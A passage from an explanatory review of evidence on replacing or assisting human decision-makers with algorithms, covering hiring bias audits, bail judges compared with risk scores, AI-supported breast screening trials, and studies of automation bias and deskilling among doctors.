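More recently, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) looked beyond résumé ranking. It tests models that anyone can download by having them act as a recruiter and judge how well a job suits a candidate, changing only the candidate's race or gender. This imitates the systems that job boards use to recommend vacancies, which the study describes as the main use of language models in hiring. Bias at this stage is hard for a recruiter to catch because people don't apply for vacancies they haven't seen.

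Asking a model whether to automate is no substitute for an audit either. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures models' leanings on workplace questions, found that every model tested gave answers favouring AI-assisted hiring. It advises organisations not to rely on a model's answers when deciding whether to adopt AI.

These audits show that replacing recruiters with a model can replace one bias with another. They do not show which bias is worse, because no recruiters judged the applications given to the models. Even a fair ranking might not be a good one, and the selective labels problem makes that hard to check.

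### Recruiters who follow a biased machine

Many employers that use hiring software keep a person involved to catch its mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works for racial bias. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers controlled how strongly the AI favoured one group.

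Participants favoured neither white nor non-white candidates when they had no AI advice or when the AI was unbiased, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. They followed it whether it favoured white or non-white candidates, so it was not simply making them more willing to act on a prejudice they already had.

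In this experiment the bias came from the machine and the human reviewers removed little of it, whereas the usual argument for automation is that the bias comes from people. But people who know they are in a study may take more care to be fair than recruiters do at work, and the correspondence audits show that real employers discriminate. HR Dive described the participants as recruiters, while the university described them only as people.

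The design also gave participants little reason to overrule the AI. If two candidates are equally good, accepting a recommendation doesn't mean picking a worse candidate, and no single choice looks wrong. The bias appears only as a pattern over many choices, and the 528 participants made 1,526 selections, or about three each. People might resist more when the AI passes over someone who is plainly better, but they would still struggle to notice a statistical pattern from a handful of cases.

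Taking an implicit association test before they started made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The test predicts behaviour poorly, but it may still be useful as a reminder. Even participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant could be swayed by them.

### Auditing recruiters and software together

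The evidence of human bias in hiring is stronger than the evidence that hunger affects judges' decisions or that fatigue affects nurses'. But it doesn't support removing recruiters, since a given model might discriminate just as much. It also doesn't support relying on a recruiter to correct a biased model. Removing names before a person or model ranks the applications is a cheap but partial remedy, because schools, clubs and addresses can reveal much of the same information.

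The stronger remedy is to audit the recruiters, the software and the two working together. An employer needs far more than a few decisions to do this. If about a quarter of applicants get a reply, a simple comparison needs roughly 6,500 applications with each kind of name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points. No individual recruiter handles that many test cases, but a company can cheaply run them through its software, which can also score the same résumé twice with only the name changed.

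Auditing people takes more effort than auditing software, because someone has to send realistic applications and wait for replies. Kline and colleagues still singled out 23 firms by sending each company at most about a thousand applications, which was enough because the worst offenders had callback gaps well above the average. Regulators could use the same method to decide which employers to investigate and to check whether a company's discrimination falls after it introduces screening software, which would test the claim that automation makes hiring fairer.

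## Bail judges compared with risk scores

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as diagnoses, success in education and reoffending. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts clearly won in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest, about half, were close to ties.

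Even when the human and the formula perform equally well, the formula can be the better choice because it costs less and gives the same answer every time. These studies mainly compared the human alone with the formula alone, but research on bail has also tested the two together.

### Why bail is a good test and a hard one

Bail judges are supposed to decide mainly by predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date or, in some places, commit a new crime. Court records later show whether released defendants did so. Many courts also assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can compare judges in the same way as in the asylum studies.

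The main obstacle is the selective labels problem, which means that outcomes are known for only some of the disagreements between a person and a machine. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his own work for a company that made small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but there was no record to check when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved. Similarly, there is no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and much of a bail algorithm's promise lies in releasing people whom judges jail needlessly.

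Researchers can estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released from the behavior of released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record, but this misses anything the judge saw that isn't in the records. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but a judge jails one because he threatened a witness. A researcher who treats the two as equally risky will make the algorithm's decision to release him look safer than it is.

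Judges may also have goals other than prediction. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer of two small children may have estimated the risk accurately. Counting that decision as a mistake would exaggerate the judge's errors.

### Simulated releases in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on bail cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They addressed selective labels by using the differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, treat the ten the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed, and count how many of the other 80 missed court. Those outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released all 80, so researchers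 can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about the missing outcomes.

In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cite both figures, explain that "crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in a national dataset.

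The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the current charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model copies the judges' usual habits but leaves out much of their inconsistency, so its success suggests that noise accounts for part of their errors. The result is better evidence for this than the size of the gaps between judges, because the researchers could check the decisions against outcomes.

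### Decisions that no preference can explain

The New York judges may still have had goals or information that the researchers missed. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for both. It checks whether accurate predictions, combined with some attitude to risk and some private information, could explain a judge's decisions.

Suppose a judge releases one group of young defendants, 40 per cent of whom miss court, and jails members of another group of the same age and race. Lenient judges have released most people like the second group, and the records show that at most 25 per cent of those this judge jailed would have missed court, even on the worst assumptions. A judge who accepts a 40 per cent risk has no reason to jail people whose risk is 25 per cent or less. Strictness or leniency can't explain this, so the judge must be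 misjudging the risk.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers the city's 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases. After a correction for running many tests, at least five of the judges (20 per cent) made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. That estimate allows for judges treating defendants differently by race and age. When it instead allows for different treatment by race and whether the charge was a felony, the figure is 32 per cent.

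The other judges may also have predicted badly, because the test detects only mistakes that no allowed preference could explain and will miss many smaller ones. Its results also depend on which preferences are allowed. If being a sole carer makes a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to jail them, releasing them out of mercy could look like a bad prediction.

The judges' worst mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. They treated these two groups too similarly, jailing some people who were very likely to turn up and releasing some who were very likely not to. For defendants in the middle, Rambachan and Ludwig found no violations.

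They then simulated replacing the judges who made systematic mistakes with a statistical rule. The rule improved outcomes for most of the weights they tried for the harm of jailing someone needlessly, but over one range of weights it did no better or did worse. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the results of replacing every judge were even more ambiguous and depended on how a policymaker weighs the two kinds of error. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

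### What judges add when they overrule a score

The New York studies compared judges with an algorithm that the judges had never seen. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation, which they can overrule. It therefore compares judges who have the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

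The score adds up points for things like age, previous convictions and pending charges. It recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overruled 54 per cent of those recommendations and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, which comes to 18 per cent of all cases.

A judge may override the score simply because they prefer to release more or fewer people than its designers did. To separate preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 85 per cent it rated safest.

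Judges had jailed some of the 85 per cent of defendants the algorithm rated safest, so their outcomes were missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated these outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone below a given score. For example, if judges who release 90 per cent of this group see misconduct in 13 per cent of those released, and judges who release 95 per cent see it in 13.5 per cent, the trend suggests that releasing everyone would produce a rate of 14 per cent. This method is reasonable because cases were randomly assigned to judges. Without random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

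They used it to estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The result barely changed when the researchers extended the line less far or gave more weight to serious crimes.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This claim is much less secure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all of them. It also implies, strangely, that the defendants the judges jailed were less risky on average than those they released. Misconduct was 15.9 per cent among the released defendants, but the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7 per cent if everyone had gone free. Since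 the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, the jailed ones would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 per cent. The uncertainty is wide enough that the jailed defendants could have been as risky as the released ones, or somewhat riskier.

Money bail may explain part of the judges' poor results. A judge who sets money bail doesn't fully control who goes free, because release depends on who can pay. The risk report given to judges had no information about defendants' finances. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often and did particularly badly when they set it. A court could address this by restricting money bail, without automating anything.

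### How the better judges differed

The judges who probably beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference to how well judges did, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The better judges seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

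The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

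Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. Better judges showed no clear change. This finding is more convincing than most claims that trivial things sway judges, because it comes with evidence on outcomes. The extra jailing brought no detectable fall in misconduct among those released.

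Angelova and colleagues repeated the New York exercise of training models to imitate judges. As in New York, the weaker judges did worse than the models trained to imitate them, but the better judges outperformed their models. So when judges depart from their usual patterns, the departures can be random or reflect useful knowledge, depending on the judge.

The hearings in this city gave judges little chance to learn anything useful. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The study is strong evidence against overrides made in this way. Judges who question defendants and hear from both sides might contribute more, and a court could test this before concluding that judges add nothing.

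### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known score based on a defendant's age and eight or so facts about their charges and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature, with no money paid. In each case, the researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the recommendation.

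The analysis covers 1,891 cases. Judges went against the recommendation in just over 30 per cent of them, usually by being more lenient. Seeing the recommendation made judges 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly change how often they were wrong about who would commit a new crime.

Random assignment solves most of the selective labels problem for this comparison. Both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges who see the score release more of those people, they must be imposing needless cash bail on correspondingly fewer. So the researchers can measure the change in each kind of error, even though they can't tell which individuals got cash bail needlessly.

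Evaluating the score alone is harder because no case in the trial was decided that way. The outcome is unknown when the judge demanded cash bail but the score would have released the person. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the results twice, once assuming the best about these people and once assuming the worst. Even under the assumptions most favorable to the score, following it automatically would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. It did not clearly reduce the number of people who committed a crime after being released.

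They also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the same cases from the same information. It too was harsher than the judges and would have imposed more needless cash bail. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of what a newer one would do. A newer model might not predict much better from the same few facts, but it could be less harsh.

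The data are interim and cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings. Still, the finding that showing judges the score made no difference is more trustworthy than most in this field, because it comes from a randomised comparison in a working court.

### Why the results differ

The algorithms differed in sophistication, but that probably isn't the main reason the studies' results differ. The mid-Atlantic score was also a simple points system, and it beat most judges. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model like the one used in New York, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 percentage points. The mid-Atlantic city had built its score from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, which may matter more.

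No risk score in this field predicts very well. One common measure is the chance that a score will rank a random person who goes on to miss court or offend above a random person who doesn't. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found figures of 64 to 73 per cent for six American pretrial tools, where a coin toss would get 50 per cent. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on more than 130 variables, is no more accurate than online workers with little or no experience of the task. This is weaker evidence against COMPAS than it seems, because the workers learned after each guess whether they were right, and judges don't get that feedback. In studies without it, people did considerably worse.

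The results also depend on which outcome a study counts, because a judge can be good at predicting one and bad at predicting another. The New York studies mainly counted missed court dates, the main Dane County analysis counted new crimes, and the mid-Atlantic study counted either. When Rambachan and Ludwig included rearrests as well as missed court dates, the estimated minimum share of judges making systematic mistakes rose from 20 to 64 per cent.

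The most important difference between the two studies is probably the threshold, meaning how high a score has to be before the tool recommends bail or jail. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the algorithm released as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations at its existing threshold, which was harsher than the judges were. The same score could therefore do better than judges in the first study and worse in the second.

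Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released. A judge demands cash bail from 20 people, eight of whom would have offended. Under the score's recommendations, 35 people would face cash bail, 13 of whom would have offended. With a higher threshold, only the 20 people with the highest scores would face it, nine of whom would have offended. The last three columns add up each decider's errors, counting each release followed by a crime as 1 and each needless bail as 0.25, 1 or 2.

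| Decider | Needless bail | Releases followed by a crime | Cost if needless bail counts ¼ | Cost if it counts 1 | Cost if it counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 12 | 17 | 20 | 29 | 41 |
| Score, as set | 22 | 12 | 17.5 | 34 | 56 |
| Score, higher threshold | 11 | 16 | 18.75 | 27 | 38 |

At its existing threshold, the risk score does better than the judge only if needless bail is less than half as bad as a release followed by a crime. At the higher threshold, the score makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better than the judge however the two errors are weighed, though the gain is small.

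In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges were clearly preferable to the PSA risk score if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100, and below 1.78 neither was clearly preferable. For anyone who considers needless bail a grave wrong, these results rule out automatically following the PSA's existing recommendations. They do not show that the PSA ranks defendants worse than judges do, because the trial did not compare the two at the same release rate.

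Data cannot determine how bad a needless bail demand is relative to a wrong release. The first can lead to someone losing a job or a home, and the second can lead to someone else becoming the victim of a crime. As with asylum, a court would have to decide how to weigh these harms before relying on a score.

### What happened when courts used scores

Courts that adopt risk scores have mostly kept the judge, and the scores have had less effect than either supporters or critics expected. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found modest falls in jailing and reoffending after courts introduced the scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

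Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Jennifer Doleac, the economist who had cited the Israeli parole study in the debate about biased algorithms, examined the results with Megan Stevenson. They found that judges often departed from the tool's advice, and that its influence declined over time. Judges were more lenient than the tool recommended towards people who were married or had a job, and harsher towards Black defendants.

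Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool strictly would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that prisoners would have behaved like released people with the same score, so the selective labels problem remains. Virginia judges may also override the tool to pursue sentencing goals it was not designed to address, which makes their overrides harder to call mistakes than those at bail hearings.

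Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not show judges relying too heavily on scores. The Dane County figures support this conclusion. Judges there agreed with the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases, but most of that agreement would have happened without it. The recommendation did influence the mid-Atlantic judges, whose release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switched from release to jail, but they still released over half of the people recommended for jail.

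Recommendations can nevertheless affect judges for reasons other than the information they contain. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release.

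This differs from automation bias, because a judge can want protection from blame without believing the score. It also suggests that some unnecessary jailing comes from judges' fear of blame, which better predictions alone would not remove. A court that wanted more releases could get some by recommending leniency in borderline cases and leaving the decision with the judge.

### Limiting overrides instead of removing judges

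There is strong evidence that an algorithm can predict better than the typical bail judge, and the mid-Atlantic study shows that most judges' overrides made outcomes worse. This is a better argument for automation than any finding about hungry or tired judges. But it applies to a score developed for local defendants, with the threshold set to match the judges' own release rate. Courts can't assume that a tool they buy will perform as well, as the Dane County results show.

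The studies more directly support changing when and how judges may overrule a score. A court could require a written reason for each override, then track how the released defendants behave and show judges their own results. The better mid-Atlantic judges show that some overrides are worth keeping. But identifying those judges would take a lot of data, because the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to rely on.

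Another option is to give the score more authority only at the extremes of risk, where Rambachan and Ludwig found the New York judges' worst mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a partly similar conclusion when they searched for the best way to combine judge and score in Dane County. The best rule they found was to follow the PSA only for people with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. On cautious assumptions, the gain was less than half an error per hundred cases, so even the best combination of the judge and the PSA would change very little in that court.

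## Breast screening: replacing one of two radiologists

In breast screening, a health service can reduce the human share of the work and count the cancers that follow, whereas researchers who compare bail judges with a risk score usually have to estimate what would have happened if the score had decided. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can take over some of the reading while a person still looks at each scan. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

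### Two readers and the cancers they miss

A radiologist who sees something suspicious on a mammogram can *recall* the woman for further tests. In *double reading*, two radiologists examine each mammogram so that one might spot what the other overlooks. German radiologists do this independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025). If either is suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. In the part of Sweden where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. They cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for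 about every 2,300 extra readings.

*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between two screening rounds, after a mammogram that was read as normal. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Researchers who re-examine the earlier mammograms find highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers. Others may have been invisible or not yet there, so an interval cancer isn't always a radiologist's mistake.

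Even with two readers, the German programme found only about 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In a Norwegian sample, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a sensitivity of 68.6 per cent for the first reader and 68.3 per cent for an AI system at the same specificity. A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, reports much lower sensitivities of 43.7 per cent for the first reader and 54.1 per cent for Google's AI. It followed women for 39 months, long enough to include cancers that first showed up at the next screening, so its lower figures do not mean that British readers are worse.

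Radiologists also disagree about whom to recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* that the two readers at one London centre disagreed about 3.9 per cent of women. The overall rate is low because most scans look normal to both readers. Among women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, the other reader disagreed more than half the time.

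### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The trial, called MASAI, used a commercial AI system named Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

1. The software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads each scan that scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read each scan that scores 10.
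3. The radiologist knows the score but first reads the scan without any marks on it. If the score is 8 or higher, she then switches on marks that show where the software sees something suspicious.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

The software never recalled or cleared anyone by itself. For the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only 7.2 per cent of scans scored 10, so most women in the AI group had a single human reader. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

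Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score before they read the scans. This might seem to invite automation bias, but they call it a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans if they know that cancer is rare among them, and look harder at high-scoring scans, where they know it is common.

### More cancers found with 44 per cent less reading

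Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier counts of cancers, false alarms and readings.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
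| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly met the trial's preset criterion of being at most 20 per cent worse on this measure. The trial makes a large rise in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish that they fell.

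The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The share of cancers that screening missed fell by a quarter, while the number of interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Two randomly chosen groups should have about the same number of cancers, yet about 420 were found in the AI group and about 355 in the control group. Chance could explain part of that gap. The rest would be cancers that were also present in the control group but had not been detected within two years.

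Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced later, and finding them early probably helps. Others might never have caused trouble. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it means the woman gets treatment she didn't need. The details are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, and AI-supported reading found no more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that cause the most concern about overdiagnosis. But the number of invasive cancers of the lowest grade also rose, from 67 to 100. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

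MASAI also changed two things at once. It removed a reader for most scans and gave the remaining readers AI support, so the benefit may have come entirely from the support. To isolate the effect of removing a reader, a trial would have to compare one radiologist using AI with two radiologists using it. For a health service short of radiologists, though, MASAI's comparison is the useful one, because it tests an arrangement with fewer readers against current practice.

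### What people add when the software raises an alarm

No group in MASAI was screened by AI alone, but the trial gives some idea of what the radiologists contributed. Even among the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, they recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have meant about 3,800 recalls, compared with the radiologists' 1,110. Hernström and colleagues conclude that people need to have the final say. They are right about the software at this threshold. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the trial doesn't show how many cancers it would miss.

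Warren and colleagues studied what happens when people overrule an AI reader. They took old scans from 50,000 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's verdict with one from Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that needed *arbitration*, which meant disagreements at one centre and every proposed recall at the other. After arbitration, the AI version had a sensitivity of 49.2 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent for two human readers, and its specificity was also very slightly higher. The AI version needed 46 per cent fewer readings but 53 per cent more arbitrations, which use up some of the time saved.

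The arbitrators removed roughly 3,900 false alarms raised by the AI or the first reader. They also rejected 93 of the AI's alarms about women who did have cancer. In 80 of these women, the cancer had originally been found only between screenings or at the next round, so the AI's alarm was a chance to find it early. Researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators often had good reason to reject the alarm.

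The arbitrators removed about 40 false alarms for each correct alarm they dismissed. Many people would accept that trade, but the choice depends on how they weigh an earlier diagnosis against anxiety and needless tests. The 48 women in whom the AI had correctly marked at least one tumour are a reason to improve the evidence that arbitrators see, rather than to remove the arbitrators, which would bring back all the false alarms. Warren and colleagues suggest making the software better at explaining its alarms.

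### Scans that nobody reads

The case for removing people is stronger when the software finds nothing suspicious. PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Its software, made by Vara, which also had staff on the research team, tagged more than half of all scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted a radiologist to look again if she cleared a scan the software had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because the alert came only after the radiologist had formed her own view, it could catch an oversight with less risk of influencing her first impression.

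With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women. This supports MASAI but is weaker evidence, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to another program for the rest, so the AI group contained fewer suspicious scans. The rates of 6.7 and 5.7 are statistically corrected for this, and the uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

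Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. When a machine's error rate is this low, reviewers overturn many more right answers than wrong ones. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7 per cent higher than with ordinary double reading, instead of 17.6 per cent, with 15 per cent fewer recalls.

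This calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which is a version of the selective labels problem. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. Among scans tagged normal, they found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. Chance or the way radiologists chose their software could explain the gap, but so could omission errors. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag.

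A Spanish trial called AITIC went further and tested letting AI clear some scans on its own. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial assessed 31,301 women in two ways. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared every scan with a score of 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy required 63.6 per cent fewer readings and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under double reading. But it raised recalls from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent of women, a larger increase than the trial's limit allowed.

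The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that ordinary double reading found. The software had cleared 11 of these by itself, about one for every 1,800 scans it cleared. The other 13 had gone to radiologists, who did not recall the women even with AI support. The strategy therefore missed few cancers by leaving low-risk scans unread. The rise in detection came from the scans that people did read, so it is not evidence that removing radiologists improves detection.

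In AITIC, every woman also had ordinary double reading, so the trial can't show how many interval cancers would follow if the AI's decision were final. In the Norwegian sample, only 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening had AI scores of 1 to 7, but 36 per cent of the interval cancers did, which is a reason for caution. Cancers that are hard for people to see are often hard for software to detect too, so a scan may be abnormal even when both rate it normal.

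AuntMinnie reported that an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found AI alone to be about as good as two radiologists. The AI worked alone only in the first reading, and the scans it flagged still went to a meeting of radiologists.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Single reading with AI relies more on one person's ability to notice when the software is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this ability in a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers chose a rating to show with each scan and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

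Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Part of each gap may be due to right suggestions helping, as well as wrong ones misleading. But even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong.

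Later experiments have found similar effects with different designs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal 63 per cent of the time without AI and 23 per cent with it. The rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. Each group had only 30 readings, so it is uncertain whether very experienced readers are unaffected.

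Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of scans. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. Omission errors are the more worrying kind for a programme that relies on AI to flag possible cancers. In another experiment, though, wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI. The second reader in an ordinary Swedish pair sees the first reader's verdict and could be influenced in the same way.

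These laboratory figures may overstate the danger in a clinic. Real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient suffers if a volunteer in an experiment is careless. Dratsch and colleagues also counted exact ratings, and two different ratings can lead to the same decision about recall. But the figures could also understate the danger. A reader who meets frequent errors has reason to become suspicious, while one who has seen the software be right for months may stop checking it. Volunteers may also take extra care because they know they are being studied.

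MASAI avoids most of this uncertainty because its results already include any harm from automation bias in real screening, carried out by 16 radiologists at a single unit in Malmö. The radiologists probably followed some bad advice, but the good advice outweighed it, at least in the number of cancers found. In a programme with less accurate software or less experienced readers, the bad advice could outweigh the good. MASAI let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read scans alone.

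### Doctors who get used to AI

People who work with AI every day may also become worse at working without it. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

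In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

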